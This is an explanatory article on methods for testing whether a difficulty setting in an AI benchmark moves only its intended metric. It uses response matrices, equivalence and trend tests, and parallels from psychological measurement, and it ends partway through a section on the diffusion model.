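# Difficulty knobs in AI capability evaluations: testing whether each one moves only its intended metric

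## What a difficulty knob is and what it should leave alone

An AI benchmark is a collection of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems and judge what each can do. Many benchmarks let the evaluator make the tasks harder by lengthening the text a system has to read, adding wrong options that look right, or enlarging a puzzle. Such a setting is a *difficulty knob*, and each of its values, such as ten wrong options, is a *level*. Evaluators use knobs to separate strong systems that all score near the top of an easy test, and also to diagnose weaknesses. For example, if scores fall as the texts grow longer, an evaluator can conclude that the system has trouble with long texts, but only if the longer texts made nothing else harder.

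The benchmark *Mem2ActBench* (2026), for example, tests how well agents use long-term memory to carry out tasks. Agents are programs built on a language model that act by calling software tools. The agent gets a request and a list of candidate tools. It must pick the right tool and fill in its arguments, the details the tool needs before it can run (a calendar tool might need a date). One experiment lengthens the list from one tool to two and then five. The evaluator can add tools at random from the library or add the tools closest in meaning to the right one, and each of these methods is a knob.

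The headline score, exact match, is the share of requests on which the agent picks the right tool and gets every argument right. It fell from 18.25% to 14.25% when four look-alike decoys were on the list. Those two figures alone can't show whether the agent confuses similar tools, because exact match also counts a request as failed when the tool is right but an argument is wrong. *Mem2ActBench* therefore also scores tool choice and arguments separately. It measures tool choice by accuracy and arguments by an F1 score, which gives partial credit and drops for both missing and wrong entries. The F1 score counts only requests where the agent chose the right tool.

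| Knob, turned from 0 to 4 decoys | Tool choice (accuracy, %) | Arguments (F1, given the right tool) |
|---|---|---|
| Random decoys | −1.00 (94.50 to 93.50) | −1.61 (29.88 to 28.27) |
| Look-alike decoys | −24.75 (94.50 to 69.75) | −7.24 (29.88 to 22.64) |

This table is a *response matrix*. Each row is a knob, each column is a metric, and each cell shows how much the knob moves the metric. The look-alike decoys are meant to make choosing a tool harder, so their *target metric* is tool-selection accuracy. The argument score is an *off-target metric*, which the knob is meant to leave unchanged. A knob has *selectivity* if it moves its target metric steadily in one direction and leaves the off-target metrics unchanged. Any change it causes in an off-target metric is *leakage*.

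On these figures, the look-alike decoys strongly affect their target metric, but they also cut the argument score by about a quarter. The random decoys barely change any score, so they aren't selective either, because a selective knob has to move its target. With one random decoy, tool choice even improved by a point. Deciding whether a drop of 1.61 points counts as flat requires an equivalence test, which checks whether the change is smaller than a margin fixed beforehand.

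The leakage figure is less reliable than it appears because the argument score covers only requests where the agent chose the right tool, and that group shrank from 94.5% of requests to under 70%. If the requests that dropped out had easier arguments, the average would fall even if no request had become harder. Dividing exact match by tool-selection accuracy gives a stricter measure of the same ability, the share of right-tool requests with every argument correct. That share is 19.3% without decoys and 20.4% with four look-alikes, so by this measure nothing leaked. An evaluator could investigate the disagreement by comparing only requests where the agent chose the right tool at both levels.

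### Harder, separately adjustable, selective

A benchmark designer may claim that a knob makes tasks harder, that the evaluator can set it without changing the other knobs, or that it changes the metric for only one ability. Evidence for one of these claims does little to support the others.

*CausalDS* (2026), a test of causal reasoning for data-science agents, has a single dial from 0 to 1 that is meant to set overall difficulty. Turning it up shifts the exam towards the higher rungs of Judea Pearl's ranking of causal questions, which runs from spotting associations to reasoning about what would have happened otherwise. It also brings in harder forms of answer, such as confidence intervals in place of single estimates, and moves the exam away from clean data. A lower score at the top of the dial could come from any of these changes. A separate constant sets the strength of each shift, so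 an evaluator could switch off two and study the third. *CausalDS* also estimates each factor's effect afterwards, with a regression that adjusts for the model and the other factors.

Two difficulty knobs can have entangled effects even when the software lets an evaluator set them separately. *ToolMATH* (2026), a benchmark of long chains of tool calls, lets the evaluator choose the number of logical steps in a problem and, independently, how closely the decoy tools resemble the right ones. Accuracy falls as the number of steps grows, even when the right tools are available, and similar decoys lower it further, especially on problems with many steps. Because both knobs affect the same accuracy figure, an evaluator cannot tell from that figure alone whether the decoys impair the agent's choice of tool or its ability to follow a long plan.

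Selectivity is the hardest of the three to establish, and some designers approach it by inspection. *GameLogicBench* (2026), which tests coding agents on the rules of video games, has a review step for tasks that turn out too easy. Reviewers judge whether they can deepen the task without changing what it measures. If they cannot, the harder version counts as a different task, which must either go through the pipeline from the start or be retired. Reviewers are right to ask this, but they may well miss a leak when they read a task, and a response matrix would test their judgement.

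### The older demand on psychological tests

Psychologists developed the reasoning behind selectivity while working on tests of people. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, asked how to show that a test measures a construct, their term for an attribute, such as anxiety-proneness, that nobody observes directly. They proposed checking a whole pattern of predictions about the construct. In their worked example, scores on an imaginary test correlate .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and .68 with an existing anxiety scale. These results leave open the possibility that the test measures academic ambition. But its correlations with social class, vocational aim and value-orientation are negligible, and they should be higher if it measured ambition.

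*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) distinguishes *convergent validity*, which is agreement between different ways of measuring the same trait, from *discriminant validity*, which is the absence of too much agreement with measures of other traits. To examine both at once, Campbell and Fiske measured several traits by several methods each and put all the correlations in one table. Two measures of the same trait should correlate more highly than measures of different traits do, ideally even when the measures of different traits share a method.

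Their classic example of failure is a social intelligence test that R. L. Thorndike studied in 1936. Three of its subtests, on memory, comprehension and vocabulary, correlated with one another at only .23 to .31. Each correlated at least slightly more strongly (.31, .48 and .47) with the subtest of general mental alertness that used the same kind of material. The results therefore did not establish that the test measured something separate from general mental alertness.

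For a knob, convergent validity means that the target metric moves, and discriminant validity means that the off-target metrics stay put. *Beyond Asking* (2026), which is about generating games for individual players, uses the two terms this way. Campbell and Fiske also noted a limit that applies to knobs. Showing that a measure of trait A overlaps little with measures of B and C is not reliable evidence about any other trait. Similarly, a knob is selective only relative to the columns in its response matrix. If *Mem2ActBench* had recorded how often the agent calls no tool at all, that column might have moved too.

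### What benchmark designers do at present

Few designers seem to go this far. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed how language model benchmarks justify the claims made with them. They began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, cut these to 2,189 by keyword, and used a language model to screen out the clearly irrelevant ones. Twenty-nine expert reviewers sorted the remaining 522 by hand and answered 21 questions about each of the 445 they kept. On the 46 articles that two reviewers coded, agreement was moderate, averaging .524 after correction for chance, where 1 would be perfect.

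Most of the articles (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, although close to half of those definitions were contested. In 61.2% of cases, the benchmark measured a composite of several abilities. Only 53.4% of the articles offered evidence that the benchmark measures what it is supposed to, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

One of Bean and colleagues' eight recommendations is to "measure the phenomenon and only the phenomenon". A task nearly always requires side skills, such as following instructions or, in 21.1% of the benchmarks, producing a fixed output format. They advise testing those skills separately and allowing retries, so that a formatting error is not counted as a reasoning failure. Their example is GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems meant to test multi-step reasoning, on which a model can also lose marks through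 bad arithmetic. They suggest letting the model answer with a mathematical expression that the scoring program evaluates, so that the model doesn't have to do the arithmetic.

This advice covers a benchmark at one fixed difficulty. A designer could follow it fully at the easiest level and still build a knob that changes the demands on side skills, for instance because each step up requires a longer answer in the prescribed format. Designers therefore need to check the side skills again at every level.

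### Why comparing models is not enough

Much recent work on what benchmarks measure leaves the tasks unchanged and looks for patterns in many models' scores. The usual tool is item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams. In its simplest form, each test-taker has an ability θ, each question has a difficulty β, and the probability of a correct answer is σ(θ − β), where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. The probability is one half when θ equals β and approaches 1 when θ is much larger than β. Richer versions give each test-taker several abilities.

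*BenchMIRT*, which the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released in September 2026, fits a statistical model with several abilities to the results of 100 language models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. The method uses no information about what each benchmark is supposed to measure. It recovered two main dimensions, which Ai2 identifies as safety and general reasoning, and some benchmarks aligned with an unexpected dimension. BBQ, a test of social bias that is commonly classed as a safety benchmark, aligned much more with general reasoning.

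Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, reached the same conclusion about BBQ's accuracy score using a different method, correlating the rankings of 53 models across benchmarks. They also found that benchmarks with the same scoring format resembled each other more than benchmarks about the same concept did (regression weights of 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept), which is the kind of method effect Campbell and Fiske described.

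Results like these are useful for raising suspicions about a knob, but they cannot show what it does, because subtracting the same number from every model's score leaves a correlation across models unchanged. Suppose that adding decoys lowers every model's tool-choice score by 20 points and does not affect its argument score. The knob is perfectly selective, and the correlation between the two scores stays the same. If the decoys instead lower both scores by 20 points, the knob strongly affects a score it should leave alone, yet the correlation is still the same. Two abilities may also correlate strongly merely because better-trained models are better at most things, and Desai and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not remove this general factor.

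There are statistical worries as well as the logical one. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, point out that benchmarks have far fewer test-takers and far more questions than the human exams the standard estimation tools were made for. Naming the dimensions is also a problem. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) audits HarmBench, a benchmark of compliance with harmful requests. It concludes that one dimension is too few to describe the scores but cannot establish which constructs the extra ones represent.

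The same gap appears in work that relates difficulty to task features. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) estimates the difficulty of coding tasks from the problem statement, the state of the code repository, the tests and the reference solution. It treats an agent's ability as the sum of two parts, one for its language model and one for its scaffold, the software that supplies tools and prompts.

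On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, Ge and colleagues scored the predictions by how often a success gets a higher predicted probability than a failure. The score was 0.786 from the problem statement alone and 0.845 with everything included (guessing would score 0.5). The extra material clearly helps to predict difficulty but may not cause it, since a task with elaborate tests may also have a larger repository and a subtler bug. They acknowledge that their experiments are predictive, and suggest probing causes by building counterfactual tasks that vary one aspect at a time, which a selective knob would generate.

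Cronbach and Meehl had already ranked the evidence this way, rating a retest after a deliberate intervention above a retest after whatever happened in between. An intervention can also change the model instead of the task. In *Benchmark Profiling*, Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025) find the weights that matter most to each of ten abilities. For each ability, they set those weights to zero (about 1% of the weights in certain layers) and record how much of the model's lead over chance disappears on each of ten benchmarks. In the resulting matrix of abilities against benchmarks, GSM8K depends more on recalled knowledge and on grasping relations between things than on quantitative reasoning.

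This is causal evidence about what one damaged model needs to pass a benchmark in its current form. It doesn't show how an intact model would perform if the problems grew longer. The method also has a leakage problem, because zeroing the weights for one ability may harm others. Kim and colleagues chose the 1% figure as the smallest cut that gave a clear signal without too much damage to other abilities.

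## How to test a knob for selectivity, with a worked example

To test a knob, the evaluator treats it as the independent variable of an experiment and the metrics as outcomes. The evaluator first names the target and off-target metrics and sets thresholds for them, then sweeps the knob through its levels while holding the other knobs fixed, and repeats the sweep with those other knobs at different settings. The evaluator waits until the sweeps are finished to test the target metric for a trend and the off-target metrics for equivalence, then fills in the response matrix and corrects for the number of cells in it.

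This example and its numbers are invented. For each item, a model gets a question and a stack of documents, one of which contains the facts needed to answer it. The model names the document it relied on and then answers. Retrieval accuracy is the share of items on which the model names the right document. Reasoning accuracy is the share of *those* items on which the answer is right. A distractor knob adds documents that resemble the right one but don't help. It has five levels, with 200 items at each.

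| Level | Right document found (of 200) | Retrieval accuracy | Reasoning accuracy, given retrieval | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 192 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 180 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 162 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 140 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 116 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.48 |

The target metric is retrieval, and the off-target metric is reasoning. The data do not show that the knob is selective, although it looks selective at a glance.

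### Setting the margin before the run

The evaluator has to fix the margin for the equivalence test before seeing results, because a five-point margin will look reasonable to someone who has already seen a four-point drop. Few people do this. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) audited 16 published claims that a compressed model, one shrunk to use fewer computing resources, performs as well as the original, and found that none stated a numerical margin in advance.

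There is no standard way to pick the number. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses 3 points on a 100-point scale of translation quality because this is about a fifth of the scores' standard deviation and smaller than the usual disagreement between human annotators. It also gives results at 5 and 7 points for readers with looser standards. *NOLLI* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of logic puzzles in English and Korean, allows 10 points either way when testing whether translating a puzzle changes its difficulty. The differences ranged from −2.7 to +5.0 points across 12 models, so all of them pass at 10 points, but at least one would have failed at 5.

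In *Equivalence Tests*, a primer for psychologists, Lakens (2017) proposes that when neither theory nor practice provides a basis for a margin, researchers use the smallest effect they can reliably rule out with the sample they can collect. This is a poor rule for a knob. In the constructed example, it gives a margin of about 13 points, a third of the total fall in retrieval, and an unintended effect that large would mislead anyone reading the scores.

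It is better to base the equivalence margin on the conclusion that the flat result has to support. The margin has to be smaller than the smallest leak that would change the interpretation. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a study of when extended reasoning fails, used a margin of 5 points, which was also the threshold for the effect that the test was supposed to help exclude. Passing the test was therefore compatible with an effect right at the threshold.

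For the constructed example, suppose a pilot run suggests the knob will move retrieval by 30 or 40 points. A change in reasoning of less than 5 points would then hardly affect the conclusions, so the evaluator sets the margin at 0.05.

### Sweeping one knob, then sweeping it again elsewhere

During the sweep, everything except the distractors has to stay the same, including the number of reasoning steps, the answer format and the scoring program. Scoring is easy to overlook. In a small side study, Singh changed only the filter that extracts the final answer from a model's output, and measured accuracy on GSM8K rose from 0.232 to 0.566 on the same outputs. Adding distractors also makes the input longer, so an evaluator who wants to vary only resemblance can start with a full set of unrelated documents and replace some of them with look-alikes.

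Where possible, the evaluator should use the same questions at every level and record which result belongs to which question. Comparing each question with itself across levels removes the effect of differences in difficulty between questions. *The Deterministic Horizon* had 5,000 results per condition but did not link them across conditions, so its equivalence test had to use three averages per condition.

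A single sweep tests the knob with all the other knobs at one setting. Distractors might have no effect on reasoning in two-step questions but impair it in six-step questions, perhaps because the model loses its place among the documents. When the effect of one variable depends on the value of another, statisticians call it an *interaction*. To find interactions, the evaluator repeats the sweep with the other knobs at different settings.

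A complete grid of three knobs with five levels each has 125 combinations, which takes 25,000 items at 200 per combination. Sweeping each knob with the other two set only to their lowest or highest levels reduces this to 44 combinations and 8,800 items. The smaller design misses any interaction that occurs only at middle settings, which seems an acceptable risk for a first pass.

### Testing the target for a trend

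Three tests of a monotone response are common, and the choice depends on how the evaluator collected the data.

*Spearman's rank correlation*, ρ, ranks the levels and the scores and measures how well the two rankings agree. With k levels and no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (k(k² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a level's rank and its score's rank. Retrieval falls at every step, so Σd² is 40 and ρ is −1, the strongest possible decline. If the five scores had come in random order, this would happen once in 120 times.

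ρ uses only ranks, so it does not reflect the size of a change. A metric that lost a tenth of a point per level would also have a ρ of −1. In the example, the five reasoning averages give a ρ of about −0.67, although the highest and lowest are only three points apart. A cut-off on correlations, such as the |ρ| > 0.5 that *Beyond Asking* uses to flag cross-talk between settings, therefore cannot replace an equivalence test.

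The *Jonckheere–Terpstra test* suits a sweep with different items at each level. It takes every possible pair of items from two different levels and counts the pairs in which the item from the harder level has the higher score, with a half for each tie. The total over all pairs of levels is J. If the knob does nothing, J should be close to

E(J) = (N² − Σnᵢ²) / 4,

where nᵢ is the number of items at level i and N is the number overall. Items scored right or wrong produce an enormous number of ties, so the variance needs a correction, which SAS's *The FREQ Procedure*, the manual page for a statistics package, gives in full:

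Var(J) = A/72 + B/(36N(N − 1)(N − 2)) + C/(8N(N − 1))

A = N(N − 1)(2N + 5) − Σnᵢ(nᵢ − 1)(2nᵢ + 5) − Σtⱼ(tⱼ − 1)(2tⱼ + 5)

B = Σnᵢ(nᵢ − 1)(nᵢ − 2) × Σtⱼ(tⱼ − 1)(tⱼ − 2)

C = Σnᵢ(nᵢ − 1) × Σtⱼ(tⱼ − 1)

Here tⱼ is the number of items with each score, which for retrieval is 790 right and 210 wrong. J is 161,600 against an expected 200,000, and its standard error, the typical size of its chance variation, is about 3,645. J is therefore 10.5 standard errors below expectation, or 7.4 without the correction for ties, and either gap is too large to be chance.

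*Page's test* is for repeated measurements, where the same models (or the same random seeds) go through every level. The evaluator numbers the levels in the predicted order of their scores, here from the hardest, 1, to the easiest, n. Within each model, the evaluator ranks the n scores from lowest to highest, and then adds up the ranks at each level to get Rⱼ. The statistic is

L = Σ j·Rⱼ,

and for m models its expected value is mn(n + 1)²/4 and its variance mn²(n + 1)(n² − 1)/144. If four models all declined in perfect order over the five levels, L would be 220, against an expected 180 and a standard error of 10. With so few models the normal approximation is unreliable, and SciPy's *page_trend_test*, a function in a free software library, computes an exact p-value instead. It doesn't adjust for ties, so each row should hold a model's average scores and not a single item's rights and wrongs.

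A significant result from such a test does not establish a trend across all the levels, because a single jump is enough to produce it. Stadler (2017), in *The Page test is not a trend test*, simulated sequences of ten levels in which only the first differed and the other nine were in random order. With ten repetitions of the sequence, Page's test was significant in 88% of the simulated datasets. In another simulation, the scores jumped after the third level and then fell steadily over the remaining seven, and the test still found an upward trend 99% of the time.

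Selectivity requires the target to move steadily, so the evaluator should also check the change at each step. In the example, retrieval drops by 6, 9, 11 and 12 points. If each level uses different items, each drop is 2.4 to 2.6 times its standard error, so the decline does not come from one jump.

### Testing the off-target metrics for flatness

Reasoning accuracy went from 0.84 on 192 items to 0.82 on 116. The standard error of the change is

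√(0.84 × 0.16/192 + 0.82 × 0.18/116) ≈ 0.044.

The change of −0.02 is less than half a standard error, and an ordinary significance test gives a p-value of about 0.65. This doesn't show that the distractors had no effect on reasoning, although many evaluators would stop here and write that they had none.

A large p-value means that the data are unsurprising if the true change is zero, but they may be equally unsurprising if it is six points. A large p-value therefore doesn't show that there was no change. Lakens found 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", and nearly all of them did so because a result was non-significant.

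An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. It starts from the assumption that the change is at least as large as the margin, and the data have to overturn that assumption. The usual procedure, *two one-sided tests* (TOST), does this once for each direction. With a change d, a margin m and a standard error SE, it computes

t₁ = (d + m)/SE and t₂ = (d − m)/SE.

With samples of this size, t₁ must be above 1.645 to reject a drop as large as the margin, and t₂ must be below −1.645 to reject an equally large rise. The metric counts as flat only if both conditions hold. In the example, t₁ is 0.68 and t₂ is −1.58, so neither condition holds.

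A quicker way to reach the same conclusion is to check whether the 90% confidence interval lies wholly inside the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests has its own 5% error rate. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, used this rule with the same 0.05 margin to check whether its scores depend on temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. In the constructed example, the interval runs from about −0.093 to +0.053, which is past the margin at both ends, so a drop of nine points is still consistent with the data.

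Running both kinds of test gives four possible verdicts, following Lakens.

| | 90% interval inside the margin | 90% interval crosses the margin |
|---|---|---|
| **Change not significant** | Flat | Undetermined |
| **Change significant** | Leakage, but too small to matter | Leakage that may be large enough to matter |

Reasoning in the example is undetermined. It would be just as wrong to announce that the knob leaks.

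Even a cell that passes describes only an average. Singh compared two compressed versions of one model on 1,000 GSM8K problems. Their accuracies differed by only 0.58 points, but 9.1% of the problems went from right to wrong between the two versions and 8.5% went from wrong to right. A knob could likewise change which items a model gets right without changing the average. Some of these changes happen whenever a model's output is random, so the evaluator needs to run the same level twice to measure how many to expect from randomness alone.

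### How many items a flat result needs

The constructed experiment could not have shown flatness whatever the model did. Its 90% interval extends 0.073 on each side of the estimate, which is more than the margin of 0.05, so even an estimate of exactly zero would have failed. The comparisons of levels 2, 3 and 4 with level 1 have the same problem. An evaluator can calculate the interval's width before the run from a rough guess at the accuracies.

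An estimate of −0.02 would pass only if its interval extended no more than 0.03 to each side. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample, so this takes about six times the items, or 1,200 per level. Even then, if the true change were −0.02, the test would fail about half the time, because about half the estimates would fall below −0.02. For an 80% chance of passing, the evaluator would need about 2,700 items per level. If the true change is zero, Lakens's formula requires a standard error no larger than m/2.93, or about 1,350 items per level.

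Singh's planning formula gives smaller sample sizes than Lakens's because it divides the margin by 2.49 instead of 2.93, which allows a larger standard error. When the true change is zero, the test can fail because the estimate is either too high or too low. Lakens's formula splits the 20% chance of failure between these two cases, while Singh's allows 20% for each. A sample planned with Singh's formula therefore has about 60% power when the true change is zero, instead of the intended 80%.

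Singh's tables are still useful for showing how the number of items needed depends on the margin. Halving the margin quadruples the number of items. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, a typical comparison needs 962 items at a margin of 3 points, 2,164 at 2 points and 8,656 at 1 point.

Testing both conditions on the same items reduces the number of items needed. The standard error is then roughly √(p/n), where p is the share of items whose result changes between the conditions, and it no longer depends on how hard the items are. Across 1,707 comparisons of compressed models with their originals, Singh found that a typical paired test needs about a quarter as many items as an unpaired one.

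Suppose the distractor sweep used the same 200 questions at every level. The right document would be found at both level 1 and level 5 for between 108 and 116 of them. If there were 112, and one in ten of those changed its reasoning result, the 90% interval would extend 0.049 on each side of the estimate. The knob would then pass only if the estimated change were almost exactly zero. With about 600 questions in the sweep, it would have an 80% chance of passing if the true change were zero.

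### Filling in the matrix

Each cell of the response matrix should hold the size of the change, its interval and the verdict. If a cell showed only −0.02, readers could take the small change as evidence of selectivity even when the interval is too wide to support that.

| Knob | Retrieval (target) | Reasoning, given retrieval (off-target) |
|---|---|---|
| Distractors, level 1 to 5 | −0.38 (−0.44 to −0.32), falls at every step | −0.02 (−0.093 to +0.053), undetermined |

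Comparing only the first and last levels is not quite enough for an off-target metric, which might dip in the middle and recover. Each level in between also needs to pass the comparison with level 1.

A full matrix includes many tests, and some can pass by luck. With three knobs, four metrics and one target metric per knob, there are nine off-target cells. If all nine had leaks exactly as large as the margin, each would still have up to a 5% chance of passing as flat. If the tests were also independent, the chance of at least one passing could be as high as 37%.

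The correction for this depends on the claim. An evaluator who wants to identify which individual cells are flat can use Holm's method, which *An equivalence test between features lists, based on the Sorensen–Dice index* applies to many equivalence tests in genetics. The evaluator sorts the cells' p-values from smallest to largest (for TOST, each cell's p-value is the larger of its two one-sided p-values). With nine cells, the smallest must be below 0.05/9, the next below 0.05/8, and so on. The procedure stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold, and that cell and all later ones count as not shown to be flat.

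Claiming that one knob is selective is different, because every cell in the row must pass. Many drug regulators similarly require a generic drug to match the brand-name product on two measures of its concentration in the blood, and the usual procedure checks one measure at a time (Boulaguiem, Insolia and colleagues, 2025, *Multivariate Adjustments for Average Equivalence Testing*).

This is an *intersection-union test*, which *Multiple Hypotheses Testing Procedures in Clinical Trials and Genomic Studies* describes as rejecting the overall null hypothesis only if every individual null hypothesis is rejected. It needs no correction for multiple comparisons, because a lucky pass in one cell cannot make up for a failure in another. However, requiring every cell to pass reduces power. If a knob has three off-target metrics and each has an 80% chance of passing, all three pass only about half the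 time when the tests are independent. For the whole row to have an 80% chance of passing, each cell needs about a 93% chance.

### Metrics that depend on an earlier step

In the example, overall accuracy falls from 0.81 to 0.48, and retrieval alone explains 32 of those 33 points. The model can't reason from a document it hasn't found, so even if reasoning accuracy had stayed at exactly 0.84, overall accuracy would have dropped to 0.58 × 0.84, or 0.49. An evaluator who used overall accuracy to measure reasoning would report the full 33 points as a leak.

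This can happen whenever one step depends on an earlier one. For example, in the shooting game in *Beyond Asking*, rewards appeared only when a player killed an enemy, so a measure of how eagerly players collected them also depended on how willing they were to fight. Dividing by the number of opportunities corrects for this, so the worked example scores reasoning only on items where the model found the right document.

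Dividing creates the same selection problem as the argument score in *Mem2ActBench*, because the knob also determines which items remain. Suppose 100 of the 200 questions at each level are plain and 100 are tangled, and at level 1 the model finds the document for 96 of each. It reasons correctly on 94% of the plain ones and 74% of the tangled, which averages 84%.

At level 5, the surviving 116 items might consist of 90 plain and 26 tangled, since a tangled question gives fewer clues about which document to look for. If reasoning had not changed, its average would have risen to 89.5% because the mix had become easier, but the observed figure is 82%. Under these assumptions, the distractors lowered reasoning accuracy by 7.5 points on both kinds of question, and selection made the drop look like only two points. With a different mix, the bias would go the other way and show a leak where none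 exists.

Adding more items doesn't fix this, because a larger sample only estimates the wrong number more precisely. A paired comparison helps, but it covers only questions for which the model still finds the right document at the hardest level, and distractors may harm reasoning least on those questions. A more thorough check is to mark the right document for the model and leave the distractors in the stack, so that every item counts towards the reasoning score at every level. However, reasoning from a marked document may be easier than reasoning from one the model had to find.

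### Flat because there is no room to move

Equivalence tests can miss a real effect when accuracy is near floor or ceiling. Suppose that distractors harm reasoning, multiplying the odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) by 0.72. A model that starts at 84% drops to 79%, and one that starts at 98% drops to 97.2%. With 200 items at each level, the first model's 90% interval runs from about −11 to +1 points and the second's from about −3 to +2. With an equivalence margin of 5 points, only the second model passes, although the knob reduced both models' odds by the same factor.

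The test goes wrong because the ceiling both compresses the change and reduces the variation in the scores, which narrows the interval. In *Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor effect*, Šimkovic and Träuble (2019) used computer simulations to show that, in some cases, the estimated difference became more biased and more certain as the ceiling or floor effect grew, and the bias affected the decisions of equivalence tests.

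Floor effects can also make a knob appear to have no effect. Three of the 15 models in *NOLLI* solved less than 3% of the puzzles, and one of these scored 0.5% on the translated puzzles in English and 0.4% in Korean. A model that can solve almost nothing in either language provides no evidence about the effect of translation, so Choi and colleagues rightly left such models out of the comparison.

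Before accepting a flat result, the evaluator should check that the metric could have moved, most directly by turning a different knob that is supposed to move it. If adding reasoning steps lowers the same model's reasoning accuracy from 84% to 60%, then the metric has room to fall, and its flatness under the distractor knob is evidence that distractors don't affect reasoning. The target metric, retrieval, also needs room to fall. If it reached the floor at level 3, levels 4 and 5 couldn't show any further decline, and hardly any items would be left on which to measure reasoning.

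A ceiling can also produce a false interaction. In the attentional blink, people shown two targets in quick succession tend to miss the second one. Psychologists disagreed about whether a harder first target makes this worse. *T1 difficulty does not modulate the magnitude of the attentional blink* surveys the experiments and finds that the accuracy curves for easy and hard first targets came together near 100% in every experiment that found an effect of difficulty, but ran roughly parallel in those that found none. The ceiling probably caused the apparent interaction by limiting how far apart the curves could be near 100%.

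### Interactions that depend on the scale

Ceilings are one case of a wider problem. In this hypothetical example, an evaluator repeats the distractor sweep with short documents and then with long ones, measuring retrieval each time.

| | Few distractors | Many distractors | Change in points | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short documents | 95.0% | 82.6% | −12.4 | −1.39 |
| Long documents | 80.0% | 50.0% | −30.0 | −1.39 |

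Distractors and document length interact strongly on the percentage scale, because distractors lower the success rate by more than twice as many points when documents are long. The interaction disappears in log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds), because distractors divide the odds of success by four in both rows, from 19 to 4.75 and from 4 to 1. An interaction can also appear in log-odds but not in percentages. If both rows had lost 12 points, there would be no interaction in percentages, but the loss in log-odds would be about twice as large for short documents.

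Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, made this argument about memory research. Researchers care about the quality of stored information, which they cannot observe, and the chance of a correct response is some rising function of that quality. In a hypothetical experiment, recall declines faster in one condition than in the other. Loftus drew four possible functions, which cannot be distinguished using the recall data. With two of them, stored information also declines faster in that condition, with the third the difference disappears, and with the fourth it reverses.

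Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, illustrate the same point with a car journey of 100 km. Going from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, while going from 60 to 70 saves about 14, so equal increases in speed produce unequal changes in journey time. They also surveyed psychologists, textbooks and journal articles, and concluded that most of the field was still unaware of the problem 33 years after Loftus's article.

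The one real argument for using log-odds on a benchmark comes from the simplest version of item response theory, in which a knob that adds a fixed amount to every item's difficulty β lowers the log-odds of success by that same amount for every model. A well-behaved knob should therefore produce unequal percentage drops. This holds only if the item response model fits the data. Loftus notes that knowing only that the curve is S-shaped doesn't help, because such a curve is steep in some places and shallow in others. An evaluator who finds an interaction should report it on both scales, and should not call two knobs entangled based on percentages alone.

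Some interactions remain whatever scale the evaluator chooses. If distractors lowered accuracy with short documents and raised it with long ones, no increasing function could make the two effects equal, because increasing functions preserve which of two scores is higher. An effect of exactly zero also stays zero, so if distractors left reasoning unchanged on two-step questions and reduced it on six-step questions, the two effects would differ on every scale.

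An equivalence test, however, can only show that a change is smaller than a margin, and the margin depends on the scale. A five-point drop from 84% is a change of 0.33 in log-odds, while the same drop from 98% is a change of 1.3. When off-target metrics start from very different scores, an evaluator who wants one standard for the whole matrix can set the margin in log-odds and convert it to points for each cell.

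## Selective effects in psychology: the diffusion model of quick decisions

Psychologists have long tested their experimental settings for selectivity, which they call *selective influence*. The term comes from Saul Sternberg's 1969 *additive-factors method*, as Smith and Lilburn (2020) explain in *Vision for the blind*. Sternberg treated a response as a series of stages, such as perceiving a stimulus and choosing an answer, whose durations add up to the total response time. A manipulation has selective influence if it changes only one stage.

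Suppose dimming a picture delays people's responses by 40 milliseconds and an awkward button layout delays them by 60. If the two manipulations slow different stages, using both should delay responses by 100 milliseconds. A joint delay of 150 would suggest that they affect the same stage.

This method uses response times alone, but people can answer faster by accepting more mistakes. Someone who responds slowly may be less able, more careful or slower at pressing buttons. The diffusion model, which Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978, is meant to separate these possibilities by using response times and errors together.

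### Evidence drifting towards a boundary

The diffusion model describes quick choices between two answers, such as whether a square has more orange or more blue pixels. In the model, a person keeps a running balance of evidence, which starts between two boundaries, one for each answer. The balance moves on average towards the correct boundary while random noise pushes it back and forth. As soon as it reaches a boundary, the person gives that answer. Mistakes happen because noise sometimes carries the balance to the wrong boundary. Noise also makes response times vary when the stimulus is the same.

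Over a very short time dt, the balance X changes by

dX = v dt + s dW,

where v is the drift rate, dW is a random step and s is the size of the noise. Researchers fix s at a constant, which sets the scale, and estimate four main parameters from the data.

| Parameter | What it represents | What should move it |
|---|---|---|
| Drift rate, v | Quality of the evidence a person extracts | How easy the stimuli are to tell apart |
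| Boundary separation, a | Caution, or how much evidence a person requires | Instructions to be fast or accurate |
| Starting point, z | Bias towards one answer before any evidence arrives | Rewards, or how often each answer is correct |
| Non-decision time, t₀ | Time to take in the stimulus and make the movement | A slower way of responding |

If the balance starts midway between the boundaries and s is 1, then

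probability correct = 1 / (1 + e^(−va))

mean decision time = (a / 2v) × tanh(va / 2),

and adding t₀ to the decision time gives the mean response time. Some invented values show how the parameters leave different traces.

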